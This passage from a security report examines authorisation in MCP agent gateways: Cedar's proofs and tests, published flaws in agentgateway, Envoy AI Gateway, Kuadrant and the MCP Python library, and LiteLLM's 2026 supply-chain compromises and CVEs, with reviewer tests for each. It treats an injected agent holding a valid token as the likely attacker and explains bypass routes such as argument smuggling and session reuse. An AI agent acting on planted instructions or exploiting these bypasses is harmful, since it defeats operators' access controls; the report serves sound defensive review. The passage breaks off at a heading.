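3. write the production code separately in Rust, with the speed and error messages that users need
4. generate millions of random policies, requests and data sets, and check that the model and the production code give the same results (differential testing)
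5. test parts that have no model against general rules, such as that a policy should stay the same when Cedar prints it and reads it back (property-based testing).

Cedar's model is much smaller than the Rust code that users run. Disselkoen and colleagues report 897 lines for the parts of the model that evaluate policies and make the decision, compared with 4,877 lines of Rust. The model therefore more easily meets Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to analyse.

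Cedar's developers proved seven properties. Three concern the basic decision: Cedar refuses every request that satisfies a forbid policy, it refuses every request that satisfies no permit policy, and every request it allows satisfies at least one permit policy. The other four are that the order of policies does not affect the decision, that Cedar can skip irrelevant policies without changing the result, that a validated policy never causes a type error, and that every function eventually finishes.

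These proofs cover every possible input to the model, which testing cannot do. They still do not prevent the outcome in the confidential project example. A forbid policy that fails with an error does not count as satisfied, so the first property holds and the call goes through. Readers therefore need to check the exact wording of a proved property before relying on it.

Disselkoen and colleagues count 25 bugs that the method helped them find:

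| Method | What it checked | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Evaluation and decisions, compared with the model | 6 |
| Differential testing | The validator, compared with the model | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Reading, printing and formatting of policies | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Whether validated policies can cause type errors | 3 |

One of the four bugs found through proofs was that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. The developers discovered it when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

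Four of the six disagreements over evaluation and decisions concerned IP addresses. For example, the Rust code accepted addresses containing octal (base-8) numbers and the model did not. None of the six concerned how Cedar combines permit and forbid policies. The errors occurred where the software interprets data, which is also where parser disagreements arise in gateways.

Differential testing shows only that the two programs differ, so a person has to decide which is wrong. In one of the six cases, the model was wrong because it rejected a valid way of writing an address. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that both programs shared.

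### What Cedar's tests missed

The developers also published nine bugs that their random tests missed. In three cases, the tests never generated an input that triggered the bug. Three more involved malformed policies or schemas, which the tests did not systematically produce, and the last three were in functions that the tests did not call.

The most worrying of the nine was an error in the Rust code for "in", the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Most role-based policies depend on this check. The developers do not describe the consequences, but the error could plausibly have allowed requests that should have been refused.

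As with Envoy's fuzzers, the amount of testing was a poor measure of its quality. In one typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were just "true" or "false", so they exercised very little of the code. The developers added another generator that lowered the share to 9.7%. A vendor that reports millions of random tests of its gateway should be able to describe what the inputs contained.

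The counts come from Cedar's own developers, most of whom worked at Amazon. However, the model and proofs are public, and a computer can check all the proofs in about three minutes, so outsiders can reproduce this part of the evidence far more easily than they could repeat an audit. It is harder for them to judge whether the seven properties are the ones that matter.

Developers can bring the proof closer to the running software. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes another Amazon authorisation engine, which its developers wrote in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and deployed in 2024. They found this more effective than trying to prove the existing Java engine correct, but it took four years. Cedar's developers decided against running code generated from Lean, partly because few programmers know the language and failures would be hard to trace.

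The OPA audit and the work on Cedar found almost entirely different kinds of problems. A proof about how an engine evaluates policies takes the data as given, so it would not have revealed that OPA let strangers edit its data. Cure53 found that problem by following the tutorial and asking what an ordinary user could reach. But 18 days of expert review would probably not have found a validator that ran forever on a few rare inputs. A gateway vendor with only one of these kinds of evidence has left the other kind of problem largely unexamined.

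### Whether a policy says what its author meant

A policy engine that works correctly will still enforce a mistaken policy. Cedar's security documentation makes users responsible for writing policies that express what they intend. The OPA and SPIRE auditors could not check for such mistakes because they had no particular company's policies to review.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes software analyses that can find some mistakes in Cedar policies by checking them over every possible request that fits a schema. They can determine, for instance, whether a policy refuses everything or whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. If not, the software produces a request as a counterexample. Torlak proved the analyses correct in Lean, assuming that the solver, the separate program that does the searching, is also correct. Amazon runs a Rust version and tests it against the Lean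 version every day.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published and found possible mistakes in three. Some policies made others redundant or overrode them, apparently by accident. These were not necessarily security holes, but their authors knew the language better than almost any customer will.

Someone still has to tell such a tool what to compare. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a developer who rewrites a rule that bars interns from creating to-do lists. The new version also stops interns from viewing the lists they already own. The analysis finds an intern who could see his lists under the old policies but not under the new ones, although only a person can decide which result the organisation wanted.

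The same problem arises when a language model writes the policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents a system that generates Cedar policies from written requirements and corrects them using Cedar's checking tools. On 200 test cases, its policy matched the reference policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 22 policies allowed or refused something that the reference did not. Counting these errors required a reference policy for each case, which a company writing its first gateway policy does not have.

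But the company can write down in ordinary language which agents may call which tools, and on whose behalf. Someone other than the policy's author can then turn each statement into requests with expected results, giving the reviewer a matrix of authorisation tests. For the support agent, one row would be a request for a ticket in a confidential project, which the gateway should refuse. Another would be a request for a ticket in a project with no confidentiality field, and the company may find that nobody has decided what should happen in that case.

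## Published flaws in open-source MCP gateways

A matrix of authorisation tests is useful only if the request the gateway checks is the one the upstream receives. In several open-source gateways, the two could differ. In an August 2026 article, Guan, who leads security at Wyze Labs, examined three places in agentgateway where this problem can arise: where the gateway turns a tool call into an ordinary web request, where a policy reads the body of a request, and where a client resumes a session.

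The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, published his account, so he had some reason to be polite about the project. But readers can check the versions and fixes he lists against public advisories and release notes, and he found two of the three flaws himself.

### Tool arguments that leave their fields

Many services offer only a web API, often described in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists each operation's path, query parameters and headers. An agent gateway can read this description, offer each operation to agents as a tool, and build the matching web request when an agent calls it.

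MITRE's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) records that agentgateway did not sanitise path, query and header values before version 0.12.0. An argument supplied by the agent could therefore change other parts of the request. Suppose the issue tracker's description puts the project's name in the path and the priority in the query string. The gateway should insert each as a single value, whatever characters it contains. Without sanitisation, a slash in the project's name could add a part to the path, and a question mark could begin the query string early. The gateway might then authorise a call to the ticket tool but send the tracker a request for something else, possibly with the gateway's own credential attached.

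Version 0.12.0 encodes path values and the names and values in query strings, so that special characters arrive as plain data. It also accepts only headers declared in the OpenAPI description and stops arguments from replacing protected headers or headers that are already set. The gateway has to do this while it builds the request because, as Guan points out, the HTTP client that sends the finished request cannot determine where an argument was supposed to end.

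A reviewer can test this with a fake upstream that records every request. The reviewer calls each tool once with ordinary values, then again with one argument changed to include characters that have a special function in URLs. The two recorded requests should differ only in the field for that argument. The reviewer can also try to add a header that the description does not declare, which should not reach the upstream. Repeating the test with the real upstream is also worthwhile, because some web servers decode a path before matching it to an operation, which could undo the gateway's encoding.

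### The same flaw in four products

agentgateway published its advisory on 5 March 2026, according to GCVE's *GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq* (2026), but it was not the only product affected. Guan recounts an earlier test by a researcher who uses the name spacewander and who examined four gateways: Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla. All four let tool arguments change other parts of the upstream request, although their developers had used different programming languages and different HTTP software.

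The same flaw appeared in four separate codebases, which suggests that it is a problem with gateways that translate tool calls into web requests, not one team's mistake. The mistake is probably easy to make because an argument in a tool call can contain text that is not allowed in a web address. agentgateway had the flaw even though it uses Rust.

The sample is small, and spacewander may have picked products in which the flaw seemed likely. Still, all four had it, which is enough to justify testing any gateway that has this feature. An advisory for a competing product is also a reason for buyers to test their own gateway, even if its vendor has never published one.

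### Rules that read part of a request

The tool-level rules in agentgateway cannot read a call's arguments, so an operator who wants to keep agents out of confidential projects needs a route rule that reads the request body. That rule can check only as much of the body as the gateway passes to it. Gateways usually limit this amount because an endless body could exhaust their memory and waiting for a complete body delays the request. According to agentgateway's *Body buffering*, the gateway streams bodies by default, forwarding them as they arrive.

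Before version 1.4.0, a rule that read a body over the limit received only the first part, with no sign that the rest was missing, but the gateway still forwarded the whole body. Guan found that a rule could block a forbidden value in a small request but miss it when it came after the limit. In the ticket example, the rule would find no mention of the confidential project, but the tracker would read the full request and open the ticket in that project.

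Version 1.4.0 of agentgateway has separate fields for the complete request body and its beginning, which had shared one name. The *CEL reference* defines `request.body` as the complete body, and any expression that uses this field fails to evaluate if the body exceeds the limit. `request.bodyPrefix` holds as much of the body as fits within the limit. It suits rules that need only the beginning, such as a check on a file's type, but not a search for a forbidden value that could appear anywhere.

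Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies, solved the same problem differently. According to Cloudflare's *All http.request.body.\* fields (except http.request.body.size)*, its rules still receive a shortened body, but Cloudflare sets another field to true when the body is incomplete. That helps only if whoever writes the rule remembers to check the field. agentgateway's design is stricter because nobody can mistake part of a body for the whole. But an oversized body makes the evaluation fail, and the effect of that failure depends on the kind of rule.

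### A Deny rule that cannot be evaluated

agentgateway has three kinds of rule. A matching Deny rule refuses a request, every Require rule must hold, and if there are any Allow rules, at least one must match. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* warns that the gateway treats an expression it cannot evaluate as false. A Deny rule that fails in this way does not match, so it does not refuse the request.

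The table applies this to an oversized body, where each operator is trying to keep agents out of the confidential project.

| Rules on the route | What happens to an oversized request |
|---|---|
| Deny if the body names the confidential project | The gateway forwards it. |
| The same Deny rule, and Allow for support agents | The gateway forwards it if a support agent sent it. |
| Require that the body does not name the confidential project | The gateway refuses it. |
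| Allow only if the body names an approved project | The gateway refuses it. |

An operator who upgraded to 1.4.0 and kept a Deny rule would therefore still have the gap the upgrade was supposed to close. Cedar has the same weakness, since it ignores a forbid policy that fails with an error. By contrast, Kyverno, another policy tool, has a failure setting for its rules on web requests that denies the request by default if evaluation fails.

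Missing data can cause the same problem as large bodies. agentgateway's *Authorization* describes a rule meant to deny everyone outside the engineering group. If a token contains no group, the rule does not fire and the request can go through. The project advises against Deny rules for most purposes and recommends Require rules that state the condition positively (the group must be engineering). Any Deny rule an operator does use should refer to something that every request has, such as the path.

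A Require rule also refuses harmless requests that happen to be large, such as a ticket with a long error log pasted into it. For most gateways that is an acceptable drawback, and the operator can raise the limit if people complain. Version 1.6 of agentgateway rejects any MCP request whose body exceeds the limit, so the type of rule should no longer matter for oversized tool calls. It also raises the amount of a model request that the gateway can hold by default from 2 MiB to 32 MiB. This makes oversized model requests rarer, but does not change how a Deny rule handles them.

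To test a rule that reads the body, a reviewer can send the forbidden value in three requests, one small, one just inside the limit and one just beyond it, and check that none reaches an upstream server that records what it receives. On version 1.4.0, the request beyond the limit would still get through a Deny rule, so the test covers the operator's configuration as well as the gateway's code. The reviewer can also repeat the test with a claim that the rule reads left out. Any rules on responses should be tested too, because `response.body` has the same limit and fails in the same way.

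### Sessions that keep their old upstream

Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a client opens a session and sends the session's ID with each later request. The gateway uses the ID to find the existing connection to an upstream. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway did not check whether a request was for the same upstream as its session.

Guan demonstrated the result with two routes. The first led to a sensitive server and had a policy that refused everything, while the second led to a less sensitive server and had a policy that allowed everything. A client could open a session on the first route and use it on the second. agentgateway then applied the second route's policy but sent the tool call over the first route's connection, to the sensitive server.

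The policy of refusing everything probably let the client open a session because the MCP rules apply to specific operations. agentgateway's examples are listing tools and calling tools, and opening a session is neither. A reviewer who tested only tool calls on the sensitive route would have seen the gateway refuse every one, and might have concluded that the route was closed.

The project confirmed the flaw and published it as GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, with a severity score of 8.1. It affected installations that used sessions and had several upstreams on different routes. Since version 1.4.0, the gateway stores the upstream's identity with each session and rejects any request in that session to a different upstream.

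The developers added a regression test that tries to use a session across upstreams. A reviewer can extend it to the operator's own configuration by opening a session on each route and trying it on every other route. With *n* routes, that makes *n*(*n* − 1) attempts, or 90 for ten routes, which is easy to automate. The order matters because moving a session from a strict route to a permissive one may expose a flaw that the reverse does not. The reviewer can also usefully change a route's upstream while a session is open, since agentgateway's control plane can push new routes into a running data plane.

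### Sessions that change hands

Session binding also requires the gateway to check who is using the session. Envoy AI Gateway put the caller's identity into each session ID to prevent hijacking. But GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package* (2026) explains that the code for resuming a session never compared this identity with the current caller's. Anyone who obtained another user's session ID could continue that user's session.

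A second weakness made this worse: the configuration for Helm, a common installation tool for Kubernetes, supplied a default seed. The gateway uses the seed as a starting value for protecting session IDs, so an attacker who knew the default could forge a session ID instead of stealing one. Operators should set their own seed and check the project's advisory for the repaired version before relying on an upgrade.

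The same property failed in MCP's official Python library, which developers use to build servers and clients. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* describes how the library looked up a session by its ID alone and kept no record of who had created it. Version 1.27.2 stores the client application, issuer and user from the creator's token and checks that they match on every later request. Checking the user is necessary because many people may use the same client application. If any of the three differ, the server returns the same "not found" response as for a nonexistent session, so an attacker cannot learn which IDs are real.

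A design review could have caught the flaw in the Python library, which had no field for a session's owner. Envoy AI Gateway had that field, and a threat model could reasonably have listed it as a defence against hijacking. Reviewers would have had to read the resumption code, or try to resume another person's session, to discover that the field gave no protection.

In that test, two users log in through the same client application, one opens a session, and the other presents that session's ID. The gateway should refuse with the same response it gives to an invented ID. A reviewer should run the test on the installation as delivered and check whether two separate installations use the same seed.

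### Two readings of one message

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard for sending requests as named fields. Field names are case-sensitive, so "name" and "Name" are different fields. Software that follows the standard reads the tool's name from "name" and ignores "Name".

Envoy AI Gateway accepted both a standard and a non-standard spelling of a message field, according to GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026). If a message contained both, the gateway took the value from the non-standard field, put it in the standard field of a new, valid message, and sent that message upstream. A separate component checking the original message before it reached the gateway would have approved one tool, and the upstream would have run another.

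Envoy AI Gateway builds a fresh request for every upstream call. This is normally an advantage, but it made this flaw worse by turning an ambiguous message into a clean one, so the upstream could not detect the problem. If the gateway had passed the message on unchanged, an upstream that followed the standard would have ignored the extra field.

The project fixed the flaw in version 0.6.0. GitLab traces the behaviour to two libraries, one of which is part of MCP's own Go toolkit. Other products that use these libraries might have the same flaw, so a reviewer should ask which library a product uses to read messages.

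GitLab lists the flaw's severity as 3.7 (Low). The score reflects a difficult attack with limited damage, which is reasonable for a gateway that bases its own decisions on the same interpretation of a message that it forwards. A company that relies on a separate check in front of the gateway would rate the flaw much higher, since it could make that check completely ineffective.

The test sends messages in which a field appears twice, with either identical spelling or different capitalization. The reviewer records the tool name at each decision-making component, in the gateway's log, and at the upstream. The names should all match, or the gateway should refuse the message. Refusing is safer because legitimate clients have no reason to send two tool names in one call.

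### A secret that everyone has

In Kuadrant's MCP Gateway, a router directs requests and a broker enforces a signed list of what each caller may use. The router also had a special path for opening connections to upstreams. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026), a request on this path skipped session validation, bypassed the broker, and could choose its destination from the upstreams registered with the gateway, which could include services run by other companies.

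A single shared value protected the path, and it was not secret. If the operator did not set one, the router used a default that is in the public source code. When Kubernetes managed the installation, the software calculated the value by hashing the identifier of a configuration object, so anyone with permission to read the object could repeat the calculation. The value was also visible in the command that started the router.

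GCVE's *GHSA-G53W-W6MJ-HRPP* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory of 19 May 2026, calls the path "unauthenticated", which is fair because the key protecting it is public. The flaw scored 9.1 (Critical) and affected every version up to 0.6.1. In mid-June, GitLab still listed no fixed version. Operators should check for a newer notice from the project and, until a fix is released, keep agents and other untrusted programs away from the router's internal path.

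The gateway failed Anderson's requirement that the check must always run. Internal paths are easy to overlook because their developers expect only the gateway to use them. A proper repair would give each installation its own random secret, prevent the gateway from starting without one, and still apply the normal checks to requests from outside.

A reviewer can install the gateway twice with its default settings and compare every secret it creates or ships with. None should match. This comparison would probably also have caught Envoy AI Gateway's default seed. The reviewer should then log in to Kubernetes with read-only access and look for the secrets in configuration objects and running commands. Finally, an ordinary agent without a valid session should try each internal path, and all its requests should fail.

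### What the stateless version of MCP changes

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 removes protocol sessions. Clients no longer open a session with an initial exchange or send a session ID with their requests. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A gateway that handles only this version has no MCP session to tie to an upstream or a user, so it cannot have session flaws of the same form as those in agentgateway, Envoy AI Gateway or the Python library.

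The other flaws do not depend on sessions. Guan notes that under either version, a gateway can still translate arguments wrongly or inspect only part of a body. The change would also not stop a gateway from reading field names differently from adjacent systems or shipping with a default secret.

The new version of the MCP specification may add another place where parsers can disagree. Suez (2026), in *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*, explains that requests now repeat the method and tool name in their headers, so that gateways can route them without reading the body. If a gateway made its decision from the header and the upstream server acted on the body, a request that named a different tool in each could bypass the policy. A reviewer should send such a request and check that the gateway refuses it.

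Clients can also keep the list of tools for a period that the server suggests, so an agent may keep using an old list after an operator has withdrawn a tool. Hiding forbidden tools would not stop the agent from calling the withdrawn tool, so the gateway has to check each call. To test this, the reviewer withdraws a tool while an agent still has the old list, then calls that tool.

Authentication, rate limits and application features can all still keep their own state outside the protocol. For example, one of the official extensions covers tasks. If an agent can fetch a task's result by its identifier, the gateway or the upstream still needs to check whose task it is, and the test with two users applies again.

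Old sessions will also remain in use for a while. agentgateway 1.4, released on 27 July, one day before the new specification, still accepts them. HKU SPACE's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec* explains that clients of that Amazon gateway have to request the new version and that nothing changes for those that request the old one. Migration can be harder for servers that store information about each session. In an Agentic AI Foundation demonstration, a single agentgateway endpoint serves one such MCP server and another without sessions.

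Suez suggests testing a gateway that puts old and new servers behind one address. A client without a session might then reach an upstream server that still uses one, and the gateway would presumably have to manage that session for the client. Clients and servers can each be old or new, so a reviewer should repeat the cross-user and cross-upstream tests in all four combinations.

### Counting advisories

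Published flaws do not show how common flaws are, because nobody knows how many researchers examined each gateway, for how long, or what they found and kept private. Guan chose agentgateway partly because its code, tests and advisories are open. Its longer list of known flaws may therefore reflect more scrutiny, and a gateway with no advisories may never have been examined.

A project can also fix a weakness without publishing an advisory that a buyer would find. The fix for incomplete bodies appears in agentgateway's *v1.4.0 beta.1* as one short line among routine changes, with no mention of security. Guan cites an advisory for each of the other two agentgateway flaws, but none for this one.

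Before version 1.5, agentgateway checked a token's issuer and intended audience against the operator's settings only if the token contained them, so a token without them passed. The release notes list the change to this check as a "breaking change", along with a new requirement for permission when a route in one namespace delegates to a route in another. Both changes affect access, but a reviewer who counted only advisories might miss them. Reviewers should therefore also read the release notes and write a test for each change to a security default.

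Severity scores have a similar problem.

| Gateway | Property that failed | Score | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | Arguments stay in their fields | 4.9 or 6.5 | 0.12.0 |
| agentgateway | A session stays with its upstream | 8.1 | 1.4.0 |
| Envoy AI Gateway | All components read a message the same way | 3.7 | 0.6.0 |
| Kuadrant MCP Gateway | Every request passes session validation | 9.1 | None listed in June 2026 |

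The argument flaw has two scores because the scorers made different assumptions. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) gives 4.9, on the assumption that an attack is difficult and requires an account but can affect systems beyond the gateway. Tenable's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) gives 6.5, on the assumption that an attack is easy and requires no account but affects only the gateway. For an agent gateway, the most realistic attacker is an agent that holds a valid token and has read a malicious instruction. This attacker has an account and the damage happens upstream, so neither set of assumptions fits perfectly.

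There is little sign that anyone has exploited this flaw. MITRE's record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. However, an operator who did not log outgoing requests would have had trouble noticing an attack.

The evidence is more useful for choosing tests than for ranking products. Argument translation failed in all four gateways that spacewander tested, and session binding failed in two gateways and a widely used library. These failures are good reasons to test both on any gateway with the relevant features, even one with no published flaws.

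## LiteLLM: two compromised releases and the audit between them

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is one of the four gateways in which tool arguments could change other parts of the upstream request. Companies mainly use it to reach many models through one interface, but it also serves MCP tools and stores the keys for everything behind it. Attackers published malicious versions in March and October 2026. Between the two attacks, BerriAI brought in outside experts, rebuilt its release pipeline and fixed many flaws in the gateway.

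### A scanner that leaked the publishing key

According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the first attack began on 19 March, when a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's release pipeline installed Trivy automatically. The scanner could read its environment, which held LiteLLM's token for publishing on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source of Python software. On 24 March the group used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

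Both versions collected keys, passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers apparently uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline, and that no malicious code reached the main branch. An audit of that branch would therefore not have found the malicious code. Customers who ran the official Docker image were safe because it did not rely on the compromised packages.

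*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three causes of the attack: all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as long-lived secrets, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. Correcting any one would probably have stopped the attack. A reviewer can check the first two by putting a harmless fake credential in the publishing step and listing every secret that the scanning step can read. The fake credential should not be on the list.

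Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers also replaced 75 of the 76 version tags of a Trivy component for GitHub's build service. A project that had pinned that component to a tag could therefore still have run the malicious code. PyPI's *Incident Report* recommends pinning to a commit hash because a hash, unlike a tag, always identifies the same content.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

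LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) gives a window of nearly three hours, from about 8:30 to 11:25. PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload.

PyPI's longer figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages. Its download count also supports the longer period. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for at most about 68,000.

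PyPI gives the length of the exposure but no clock times, so the start and end are uncertain. An operator searching old build logs should cover the whole period from 8:30 to 16:00 UTC, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon and relied on the 40-minute figure might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

The damage took months to become visible. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reports. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 organisations but stressed that its count measures exposure, not confirmed break-ins. Many files contain working credentials but nothing that identifies their owner, so some companies may not know they are affected.

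### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to examine the build and publishing chain. It also hired Veria Labs to test the gateway's security and review the planned pipeline improvements. Dholakia and Jaff report that Veria Labs also independently reviewed LiteLLM's check of the last 20 releases.

For each release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, LiteLLM fingerprinted the package, scanned it for known signs of the attack, and compared its contents with the matching commit in the source repository. This check is worth copying because the comparison covers any difference from the source, so it can expose malicious code that nobody has seen before.

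The new pipeline ran unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives the build service a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. It began signing its Docker images and released version 1.83.0 through the new pipeline on 30 March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

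A bug bounty followed in April, but it paid only for supply-chain compromises ($1,500 to $3,000) and for access without an account ($500 to $1,500). It paid nothing for flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator, although several of LiteLLM's worst flaws were of this kind.

### Three flaws disclosed in April

On 27 March, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, on the evidence so far, nobody could attack the LiteLLM proxy without logging in. One week later, the company disclosed a critical flaw that made such an attack possible in some installations. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes this flaw and two High-severity ones, all fixed in version 1.83.0.

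Veria Labs found the critical one, CVE-2026-35030. When an operator turned on login with JWTs, LiteLLM looked up each caller's identity and kept the answer in a cache to save time. It filed the answer under the first 20 characters of the token. A JWT begins with a header that names the signing algorithm, in an encoding that uses four characters for every three bytes. The 20 characters therefore represent only

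20 × 3/4 = 15 bytes.

A common opening for the header, `{"alg":"RS256",`, is exactly 15 bytes long, so the part of such a token that LiteLLM used contains the name of the algorithm and nothing about the user. An attacker could forge a token with the same beginning and receive another user's identity from the cache. LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token as the cache key.

To test this, a reviewer can log in as two users whose tokens use the same algorithm, then send a third token with an invalid signature while the first two identities are still in the cache. The gateway should tell the two users apart and refuse the third token. A reviewer would miss the flaw by testing each token with an empty cache, or by testing only the default configuration, where JWT login is off. A large company may well turn JWT login on.

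The security firm Lakera found CVE-2026-35029, a flaw in the endpoint that changes the gateway's configuration. The endpoint checked that a caller had logged in but ignored the caller's role, so any logged-in user could change the configuration, and from there perhaps read files, take over an administrator's account or run code on the server. The fix limits the endpoint to administrators. A reviewer can test for similar flaws by calling every control-plane endpoint once with each role and comparing the results with a written list of who may use it.

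The last of the three combined several weaknesses in password storage. A gateway should store a hash of each password, a value from which the password is hard to recover. LiteLLM stored hashes without a salt (random data that gives identical passwords different hashes) and in some cases stored the password itself. Several endpoints returned the hash to any logged-in user, and one login endpoint accepted the hash in place of the password, so a stolen hash was as useful as the password. LiteLLM moved to a stronger method with random salts and removed hashes from its replies. A reviewer can create a test user, check that no reply contains that user's stored hash, and check that logging in with the hash fails.

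Dholakia and Jaffer point out that an attacker needs a valid key to exploit either of the High-severity flaws. This requirement does little to protect an agent gateway, because the most realistic attacker is an agent that already has a valid key.

### Credentials in the logs

Six days before the first attack, LiteLLM (2026) reported a different leak, which it rated high severity. If a custom guardrail (a content filter that the operator writes) returned the whole request, LiteLLM logged it with the caller's original headers, including keys in plain text. Administrators could read the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read them there.

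The gateway routed every request correctly, so tests of its access decisions would not have revealed the leak. A better test is to put a different fake key in each place a secret may travel (the request headers, the request body, the tool's reply), run the request through every guardrail, and search all logs and monitoring systems for the keys. The test should include failed requests, since error messages often contain more than normal log entries.

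Responses need the same attention as requests. While investigating the October attack, LiteLLM found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes the user's GitHub login token in the body of a response (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). A gateway that logs response bodies will then store the token.

Removing secrets from logs can also cause outages. In August 2026, a LiteLLM developer passed the gateway's record of failed attempts through a function that masks credentials. The record contained a reference to itself, which the function copied in full, so the record roughly doubled in size with every retry. This brought down one customer's gateway in September, when a model provider and a database failed at the same time (LiteLLM, 2026). A reviewer who recommends masking should ask the vendor to test it with long chains of retries.

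### Flaws that surfaced after the audit began

More flaws came to light over the following months, most of them from people outside the audit.

| Flaw | Property that failed | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The gateway treats an API key as data and never as part of a database command. | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Only administrators can make the gateway start a program. | 1.83.7 |
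| CVE-2026-59823 | The gateway sends a provider's key only to that provider. | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | The host name in a request does not affect whether the caller has to log in. | 1.84.0, with later hardening |

A researcher reported CVE-2026-42208, a SQL injection, through the bug bounty. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so it was in the gateway when Dholakia and Jaff made their claim about attacks without a login. The flaw was in the code that checks API keys, which has to handle input from callers it has not yet identified. To test for such flaws, a reviewer can send invalid keys containing characters that have a special meaning in SQL and record the commands that reach the database, in which only the value being looked up should change.

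CVE-2026-42271 came from the same mistake as the configuration endpoint flaw, a missing role check. Two endpoints let any user with a valid key preview an MCP server before saving it, and for one type of server the preview started a program on the gateway's machine. DepScope's *litellm known bugs* lists a third case, also fixed in 1.83.7, in which any user with a key could run code through an endpoint for testing prompts. LiteLLM had added a role check to the configuration endpoint in 1.83.0 but left similar endpoints open for several more versions. The retest after a finding like Lakera's should therefore cover every endpoint that needs the same check.

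Attackers have exploited one of these flaws, CVE-2026-42271. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June, without giving details of the attacks. Help Net Security calls it the second LiteLLM flaw exploited within a month, but does not name the first.

LiteLLM told users in April that exploiting the preview endpoints required a valid key. Researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker could get around this requirement by combining the flaw with CVE-2026-48710, the Host-header bypass in Starlette, a library LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. According to LiteLLM, the bypass worked only in installations that met three conditions. A reviewer can test for it by requesting every administrative page without a key while varying the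 host name, and every request should fail. Severity ratings that assume a valid key need to be reassessed whenever someone finds a way around the login.

In October, Check Point, another security firm, published two flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* identifies them as CVE-2026-35029, the configuration flaw from April, and CVE-2026-59823, a new flaw that let any user make the gateway send a request, with the provider's key attached, to a server of the user's choice. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives their scores as 8.7 and 5.3. The second score seems low for a flaw that exposes a credential, and a gateway's operator would probably rate it higher. Testing with a fake upstream that records the credentials it receives would have caught this flaw.

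ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports Check Point's view that both flaws are well-understood types of error. This helps buyers because ordinary web security testers can find such flaws without special knowledge of AI.

Other flaws suggest that many more remained to be found. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more that let a low-privilege user become an administrator and then run code. That user could then decrypt all the stored provider keys, because the key that protects them is on the same machine. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* (2026) lists an MCP endpoint that failed open. When a key failed validation, a fallback could replace the result with an empty identity and let the request continue. Sending a single request with an invented key would have revealed this flaw.

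LiteLLM also changed quickly, which made it hard to review. In May, a team from STAR Labs prepared for Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated products. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes how new LiteLLM releases kept breaking the team's attacks, and how the team built four complete attacks against four successive versions. The team also found flaws that could be exploited without logging in, but these depended on non-default settings, which the contest rules excluded. The contest results therefore provide little evidence about the security of installations that use non-default settings such as JWT login.

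STAR Labs followed LiteLLM's public code changes while it worked. LiteLLM worries that attackers do the same, using AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade. In November it opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. Users of the free version may therefore run a gateway with a serious flaw already fixed for customers, so a reviewer should record whether an installation uses the private registry or the public releases.

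### One leaked key and the October release

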